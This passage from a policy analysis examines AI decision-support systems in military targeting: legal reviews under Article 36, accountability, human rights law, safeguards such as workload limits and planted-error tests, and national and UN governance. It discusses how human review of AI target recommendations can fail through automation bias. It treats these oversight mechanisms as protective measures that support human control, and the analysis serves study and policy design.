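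The standard may also change as armies adopt AI. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, predicts that some of the vaguer elements of targeting law will become more objective. This could help investigators, who could compare a commander's decision with the software's estimate. But if most commanders follow the software, following it could come to seem reasonable simply because it is normal, and an officer who rejects its advice could have to explain why. To prevent this, courts and armed forces would have to keep asking whether the officer had good grounds for relying on the particular output in each case. The standard for more junior personnel also appears unsettled. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's main targeting doctrines do not yet specify what standard applies to a soldier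 who acts on an AI-derived recommendation.

### Whether decision support needs an Article 36 review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon is plainly a weapon, so it needs this review. But the treaty does not define "weapon", "means" or "method" of warfare, and Klonowska writes in the paper *Article 36* that this leaves it unclear whether decision-support systems without weapons need a review.

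Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that many AI decision-support systems require legal review under Article 36. Software that is an integral part of a weapon system needs a review along with the weapon. Other software needs a review if it is a "means" of warfare, which Buchan defines as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Under this test, Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" need a review because they help to find targets, even though people make the final decisions. Software for mapping terrain or navigation does not need one.

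The ICRC takes a similar position for slightly different reasons. It classes AI that influences how weapons are used as a "method" of warfare, and says states must review decision-support systems that form part of the process in which a weapon is expected to be used. The review should cover users' behaviour, including automation bias, as well as the technology. The ICRC also suggests reviewing every decision-support system involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at a minimum as "policy or good practice". This wording implies that the treaty may not require all of these reviews. A post on the ICRC's law blog (2022) goes further, arguing for reviews of "technologies of warfare" in general because technology without weapons can affect military capabilities just as much as weapons can.

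There are good arguments against such a broad duty. Lawyers historically treated "means" of warfare as another word for weapons. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, conducts reviews as a matter of policy and covers only weapons and weapon systems. A broad reading also has no obvious stopping point, because radios, weather forecasts and spreadsheets all influence how armies use weapons. Even Buchan's exception for maps is doubtful, because outdated maps contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

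A further but weaker objection is that the lawfulness of software which ranks targets depends entirely on how staff use it. Article 36 covers use in "some" circumstances as well as all, and reviewers can attach conditions, such as requiring staff to check recent imagery before acting on a recommendation. Deciding which software to review is a more serious problem, but states could deal with much of it by reviewing software that nominates targets or estimates civilian harm and leaving out general office tools.

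Updates raise a similar difficulty. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, while Khachatryan calls for continual reassessment as software evolves or takes in new data. A new version of a language model may have the same purpose as the old one but give different advice. A state could run the same tests on every version and repeat the full legal review when the results change significantly, which would mostly meet both demands.

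Settling the scope of Article 36 would not by itself make reviews common. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, mostly in secret. Reviewers also face a technical problem, because a system may distinguish soldiers from civilians well in tests without anyone being able to explain how. Buchan warns that such a system's compliance may be "more luck than judgement".

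### Responsibility when many people contribute

States and people cannot transfer their legal responsibility to a machine. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and an injured party does not normally have to prove which officer made the mistake. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because it depends on what a particular person knew and intended. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an officer who honestly believed a false recommendation would usually not be guilty of it, even if careless. A superior can be liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed one.

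Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, ask whether responsibility lies with programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders or their superiors. Blanchard and Bruun call this the problem of many hands. It also arises for autonomous weapons, but responsibility is harder to trace with decision support because it can influence more of the targeting cycle. Several people may each make a small mistake that would have been harmless if the next person had caught it, as with the school in Minab. The state can then commit a serious violation for which no individual is criminally liable.

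Unclear responsibility also gives officers a reason to accept the software's advice. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the software can expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. They want armed forces to state explicitly who is responsible for designing, deploying and using each system. This would help only if officers risked as much by accepting a recommendation without checking it as by wrongly rejecting one.

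To reconstruct a decision, an investigator would need records from each person or organisation that influenced it:

| Who contributed | Possible failure | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A fault known from testing, or a harmful update | Exact software version, test results and known limits |
| Staff who maintain the data | An old or false entry | Source and date of each item, with every later correction |
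| Commander who configured the system | A cut-off score that was too low | The setting, who approved it and why |
| Analyst | A missed conflict between sources | Which images and reports the analyst opened, and when |
| Approving officer | Approval without real review | The screen as the officer saw it, alerts dismissed, time spent and reasons given |
| Unit that attacked | Failure to call off the strike | Sensor footage and messages up to the moment of impact |

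Khachatryan argues that effective precautions require tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. The system has to save its original output, since a language model may not give the same answer twice. An explanation the model writes afterwards cannot replace that record because it may not describe how the model reached its recommendation. Investigators also cannot fully determine from logs what a person was thinking. An officer can leave an image open for four minutes without studying it, so a sentence in the officer's own words about why the target is lawful would be useful evidence. Writing it takes time, but outside self-defence, few strikes should be so urgent that an officer cannot spare a minute.

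### Human rights law and databases of whole populations

The rules on attack protect people when somebody plans to attack them. A system that scores everyone in a territory affects people long before that, most of whom will never be targets. It may need their phone records, contacts and movements to model ordinary behaviour. Blanchard and Bruun observe that decision support therefore also has implications under international human rights law.

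Human rights law prohibits discrimination and arbitrary interference with privacy. A government would have to justify collecting the data, and the accuracy of the resulting target list would not justify it. The government would also have to consider whether the scores count against people because of their ethnicity, their neighbourhood or a relative's politics. These duties continue in wartime, although the law of war influences what counts as arbitrary. Whether they apply outside a state's own territory is disputed. The United States and Israel have long resisted applying human rights treaties there, and that is where they are most likely to use such databases for targeting.

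Human rights law may provide a second basis for legal reviews. According to JUSTICE, the UN Human Rights Committee has said that protecting the right to life calls for preventive measures, including reviews of whether new weapons are lawful. This could matter for states that have not joined Additional Protocol I. But the committee was also referring to weapons, so it is unclear whether its statement covers software that only gives advice.

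## Governance: which controls suit decision support and which suit autonomous weapons

The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, but armed forces mostly decide for themselves how to make sure their staff do it. Governments have debated safeguards for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Many of those safeguards would do little for decision support, because errors in decision-support software cause harm through the people who act on its output.

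### One false identification in two systems

Suppose an image-recognition model mistakes a tractor towing an irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher. Blanchard and Bruun use a similar error, in which software identifies a civilian as a combatant, to compare decision-support systems with autonomous weapons.

If an autonomous drone hunting launchers in a valley uses a model that mistakes a tractor for a launcher, the drone will attack the tractor unless something prevents it. Most safeguards that could protect the driver have to be in place before takeoff. Developers could test the model on farm machinery, and the commander could confine the drone to a road with no farms nearby or limit its search to 20 minutes instead of two hours. After launch, the main remaining safeguard is an operator who can abort the attack over a working radio link, but the operator may have only seconds to notice the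 mistake.

If a headquarters uses the same model to scan video, the tractor appears on a list of proposed targets, and the driver is harmed only if people believe the list and act on it. An analyst could compare the video with older images or send another drone. The approving officer could ask what evidence there is besides the model's detection. The crew carrying out the strike could call it off if they see a tractor.

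Having more than one person review an identification gives much better protection only if each person examines the evidence afresh. On the USS Vincennes, one operator's mistaken F-14 label appeared on the ship's large screens and misled others. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of false identifications. Out of 100 false identifications, 16 get past both reviewers if they use separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, but 40 do if the second reviewer sees only the same image and makes the same mistakes.

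The two systems therefore need different controls:

| | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | Target types, area, duration and number of attacks | Number of recommendations, the evidence staff see, and who may approve |
| When | Mostly before activation | Throughout the targeting cycle, until the attack |
| What is tested | The device, in conditions like those where it will operate | The software and its staff together, at a realistic workload |
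| What is measured | How often it misidentifies objects or exceeds its limits | Share of bad recommendations that staff catch, and of good ones they reject |
| What is logged | Settings, sensor data and each engagement | Software version, recommendation, evidence opened, time spent, decision and reasons |
| What triggers a halt | Reaching the limit of its area or time, or conditions outside its tests | Too little time for review, a falling catch rate, out-of-date data or an untested update |

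Some systems fit both categories. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that connect decision-support software to fire-control systems so that the software can cue a weapon automatically. They also warn that a decision-support system becomes a de facto autonomous weapon if its operators passively approve what it recommends. Governments could act on this warning by requiring any headquarters that cannot show its staff catch a reasonable share of errors to reduce their workload or accept the restrictions that apply to autonomous weapons. A system's classification would then depend on its use as well as its design.

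### Limits on an autonomous weapon

Simple arithmetic shows why limits on area and duration reduce mistaken attacks:

expected mistaken attacks = similar-looking civilian vehicles per hour × hours × false-alarm rate

If the drone encounters 50 tractors and lorries an hour and mistakes 0.5% of them for launchers, it would make an average of 0.5 mistaken attacks in two hours. If the commander restricts it to half the valley for 20 minutes, and traffic is spread evenly, the average falls to about 0.04.

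The limits also reduce the number of launchers the drone finds. If launchers, like farmers, are spread evenly, it finds only a twelfth as many, and the ratio of mistaken to correct attacks does not improve. The limits are worthwhile when the commander knows where and when the drone is likely to find launchers but unlikely to find farmers. Setting them well therefore requires good intelligence, which may come from decision-support software.

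A weapon can also be limited by target type. One that attacks only objects emitting a particular military radar signal would not attack tractors, but the enemy could escape it by switching the radar off. The Patriot system's mistaken attack on a British Tornado in 2003 supports narrow limits of this kind, because narrower criteria could have spared the aircraft, though at the risk of missing a type of missile that nobody expected Iraq to own.

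### Safeguards for decision support

For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue, safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what the software gives them. Time is a precondition for all three, so an obvious safeguard is a limit on volume. A headquarters can calculate it from its own staffing:

daily limit = reviewers × working minutes each ÷ minutes needed for each recommendation

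Ten reviewers who each have 360 minutes a day and need 12 minutes for each recommendation can handle 300 a day, or 150 if two of them must examine each one independently. The drawback of such a limit is that staff postpone or ignore everything above it, which may include real launchers. A limit also achieves nothing if officers still approve each target in 20 seconds. The evidence for such limits is indirect. The worked example of Systems A and B shows how volume can multiply mistakes, but only a trial could establish whether 12 minutes is enough.

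Independent verification means checking a recommendation against evidence that the software neither selected nor produced, such as new drone footage or a report from someone nearby. The Minab strike is the clearest example of its value, because current images would have shown a school. One strike is not enough to estimate how often verification would prevent a mistake, but few other safeguards are supported by even one example from a real war. Verification is also one of the slowest safeguards. If a drone takes an hour to arrive, a mobile launcher may be gone. The delay matters much less for fixed targets, such as a building that has been on a target list for months, so staff could require new imagery for all of them.

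Users can read a display of the software's uncertainty in seconds, but the evidence that it helps them is poor. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, statements of confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The display can also mislead users, as with the Air Force program whose reported confidence far exceeded its accuracy. A headquarters could test its own software by checking whether about 80% of the recommendations given with 80% confidence were correct. If they were not, it should remove the confidence figure from the display.

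Override rates, the share of recommendations that officers reject, are easy to record, but a low rate can mean either that officers are careless or that the software is excellent. Setting a minimum rate would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations. The rate is more useful as a warning. If it falls from 8% to 1% in a month and the software has not improved, a supervisor should find out why.

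Planting errors among the recommendations addresses the weakness of override rates, because the organisers know which recommendations are wrong. The DASH trials could also have used this method. Similarly, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If a cell that reviews 500 recommendations a day also receives ten planted errors a day, its workload rises by 2%, and it reviews 50 planted errors in five days. If it catches 30 of them, its catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to five points would take nearly 400 planted errors, or about five weeks of testing.

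A planted target could reach a weapon, so the platform must remove every one before that can happen, even if the whole staff approves it. Bainbridge objected to artificial failures because they make operators distrust the system. Planting errors at a low rate and revealing them soon afterwards might limit that distrust, but it is not known whether this would work in a targeting cell. Staff could also learn to recognise unrealistic planted errors while still missing real ones.

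Re-approval after a model update matters because officers learn a particular version's faults. If the old version confused tractors with launchers and the new one confuses school buses with troop carriers, experienced officers may check the wrong things for a while, even if the new version is more accurate overall. Re-approval takes time, and staff keep using the older model until it is finished. A military could shorten the delay by running each new version on a fixed set of past cases with known answers, which might take hours, and repeating the full exercise with staff only if the results changed noticeably. In the crisis simulations, different models and even small changes of wording produced very different advice, which is good evidence that updates need testing but does not show how many mistakes re-approval would prevent.

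Shutting down a decision-support system requires more care than shutting down an autonomous weapon. An autonomous drone can usually abandon its search without putting anyone at risk, but a headquarters that shuts down its whole platform may lose warnings of incoming attacks or information about where civilians are. It would be better to stop the software from nominating new targets and keep the other functions running.

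### Design, command orders or each decision

Most safeguards for decision support assume that an officer should examine each recommendation. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, disputes this in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that people control a military AI system best when they design it, and that last-minute human intervention is least reliable when the stakes are highest.

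In Santoro's example, an intelligence report links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who then see a white van have to judge it by its movements, the time of day and its distance from known threats. Santoro reasons that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. Any method has to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Santoro wants political and military leaders to set that balance beforehand through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not vary between soldiers. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

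Some evidence supports Santoro's objection. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people often made results worse by overruling an AI that was better at the task than they were. But the objection is to an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has "no more information than the system itself possesses". An officer reviewing a building for a strike next week has time and can get new information, so the objection is much stronger for air defence than for most planned strikes.

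Monitoring the system as a whole would also miss rare mistakes. If a system's share of false identifications doubled from 1% to 2%, 100 attacks would include about two mistakes instead of one, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. Often nobody would know that an attack was a mistake until much later. Consistency is also a drawback when the design has a fault, because the fault affects every unit that uses the software, while soldiers make different mistakes from one another.

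Command orders are an intermediate form of control. A commander can narrow the permitted targets, require approval from a more senior officer, or ban strikes near a market on market days. Blanchard and Bruun call such arrangements control architectures, and cite a proposal by S. K. Devitt for "advance control directives", through which commanders would take moral and legal responsibility for an autonomous weapon before its use. Commanders can use orders to respond to local conditions that designers could not foresee, and can usually change an order faster than engineers can change a model. But this control does not guarantee restraint. If the testimony from Gaza is accurate, commanders there used it to permit more civilian deaths.

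The ICRC, like Amoroso and colleagues, wants a person to exercise judgement on each decision. This takes the most time, but it is the only one of the three approaches that can respond to facts that emerge after the orders are written, such as a family moving into the building. For decision support, design and orders can prevent many errors and give officers enough time for review, but they cannot replace that review, because without it no person has decided whether the particular attack is justified.

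### Weapons without live oversight

For an autonomous weapon, live oversight means that an operator watches the weapon as it works and can intervene. This protects civilians only if the operator has time to act and can recognise a mistake that the weapon cannot. Both conditions may fail when a ship defends itself against incoming missiles. An enemy can also jam the radio link, and Blanchard and Bruun observe that militaries want autonomous weapons partly because the weapons can operate where communication is impossible. If a commander has restricted such a weapon to one type of military object, in an area known to be free of civilians, for a short time, then people have already made the important judgements. Adding an operator who can only watch would not give them much more control.

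This argument is convincing for missile defence and perhaps for attacks on warships in an empty stretch of sea. It is much weaker for a weapon that targets people in a town, because after launch civilians may enter the area or a fighter may surrender, and the weapon would have to detect a change that its commander had not foreseen. Permission to operate without live oversight should therefore depend on how predictable the weapon's surroundings are as well as on its accuracy.

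The same reasoning does not justify unreviewed decision support. Limits on area and duration can make an unsupervised weapon acceptable, but a decision-support system can produce a target list that covers a whole country for months. If officers stop reviewing the list, the system loses its main safeguard and has no such limits to replace it.

### National policies

The main US rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, last revised in January 2023. It does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. A weapon must stay within limits of time and place that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon must test a weapon again after any change to how it operates, including one that results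 from machine learning.

Three senior officials must approve a weapon that needs special review before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". Under a law summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. But the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

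These rules may soon change, if they have not already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to the rules.

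Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could endanger US personnel and allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. These questions are reasonable, but they concern weapons, and even the 2023 version appears to leave out a platform such as Maven, which recommends targets but is not part of a weapon. The directive requires new tests when a drone's recognition software changes, but it does not seem to require them when Maven's software changes, though the Pentagon may well test it anyway.

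British and NATO policies are broader and less specific. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets ethical principles for all military AI and calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added a directive, JSP 936, on making AI dependable throughout defence. NATO adopted six principles in 2021, including reliability, traceability and "governability", which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. All of these can apply to decision support, but each headquarters must still work out how many targets an officer can properly review in an hour.

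### International talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons made some progress in 2026 but produced no treaty. In September the group of governmental experts agreed on "a set of elements of an instrument", as Aurel Sari reported on EJIL: Talk!. In November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what to do with these elements. Because the convention works by consensus, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

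The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) had published a working paper in August on what a binding treaty should contain, and it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

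The UN General Assembly recognised in Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 that military uses of AI extend well beyond weapons, as the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) explains in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. A year later, Resolution 80/58 called for informal exchanges among states, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. Most states there wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every country, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

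The United States and Russia had voted against Resolution 80/58. The United States stayed away from the exchanges, having said that letting the UN determine AI's future would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. Russia attended and said it could accept a dialogue based on consensus, which would let any state block an outcome. China had voted for the resolution and supported a new process, although Just Security expects it to be wary of rules that limit its own military.

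The Netherlands began a separate initiative in 2023, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also include companies and researchers. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that about a third of the countries attending endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027. The United States led a similar effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but has suspended its work on it.

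In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both governments keep to it, "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds would meet it.

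| Rule or forum | Status in December 2026 | Coverage of decision support |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Internal Pentagon rule, with an update ordered | Probably only software that is part of a weapon |
| British and NATO policies | In force as policy, not treaty law | Yes, in general terms |
| UN weapons talks | Drafting continues in 2027–28 | Not as such, though some linked software might count |
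| General Assembly resolutions | Not binding | Yes, within military AI as a whole |
| REAIM summits | Not binding | Yes, within military AI as a whole |
| US–China understanding | No published text | Yes, if Bessent described it accurately |

The strictest and most detailed rules in the table apply to weapons, while the rules that clearly cover decision support are mostly general principles.

### Three options for international rules

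Blanchard and Bruun write that states could include decision support in the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or take no specific approach.

Including decision support in the talks on autonomous weapons would draw on a decade of expertise in how people and machines share targeting decisions. It would also help with systems that fall between the two categories, such as Patriot. But the experts' group has mostly avoided rules for particular technologies, so it might overlook problems specific to AI, or lessons from AI's use in fields such as health care and policing. Decision support also has many more uses than autonomous weapons, so the group would have to either consider only the few systems that most resemble weapons or spread its time too thinly.

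The November outcome makes this option less attractive than it was when Blanchard and Bruun wrote in 2025. The group has two years to draft an instrument whose legal form is still in dispute, and any party can block consensus. Adding a large new subject would give opponents more reasons to delay. The group also focuses on weapons that act without human intervention, so unless states changed that focus, its work would do little to address cases where an officer intervenes but has no time to think.

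A separate process could focus on that officer. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that it could be part of the General Assembly's work on military AI or of REAIM, or an expert group within the weapons talks. Agreeing on its scope would take time, and the two processes could set contradictory rules for systems that both cover. States of all sizes already struggle to engage properly with the UN's many working groups, as Just Security points out. The United States would probably not take part under its current government, and its absence would matter a great deal because it runs Maven.

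If states took no specific approach, they could discuss military AI as a whole without new meetings. Blanchard and Bruun expect the results to be too general to include detailed safeguards, and the existing principles support that prediction.

Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the systems could justify any of the three options, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed. The differences in safeguards favour one, provided it is narrow. A working group under the General Assembly could cover only software that nominates targets or estimates civilian harm, and exchange drafts with the weapons experts on borderline systems. It could start by agreeing on how armed forces should test their staff, for example with planted errors, without asking anyone to publish results that would help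 an enemy.

A military can limit its officers' workload, or plant errors to test how many they catch, without waiting for an international agreement. Some militaries may hesitate to limit workload because they fear becoming slower than an enemy that sets no limit. Common rules could reduce that fear only if states could check compliance, which would be difficult because a foreign inspector cannot tell from outside a headquarters how long an officer spent on a target. Planting errors raises this problem less because it slows work only slightly, and a military benefits from knowing how many mistakes its staff miss, whatever its rivals do.
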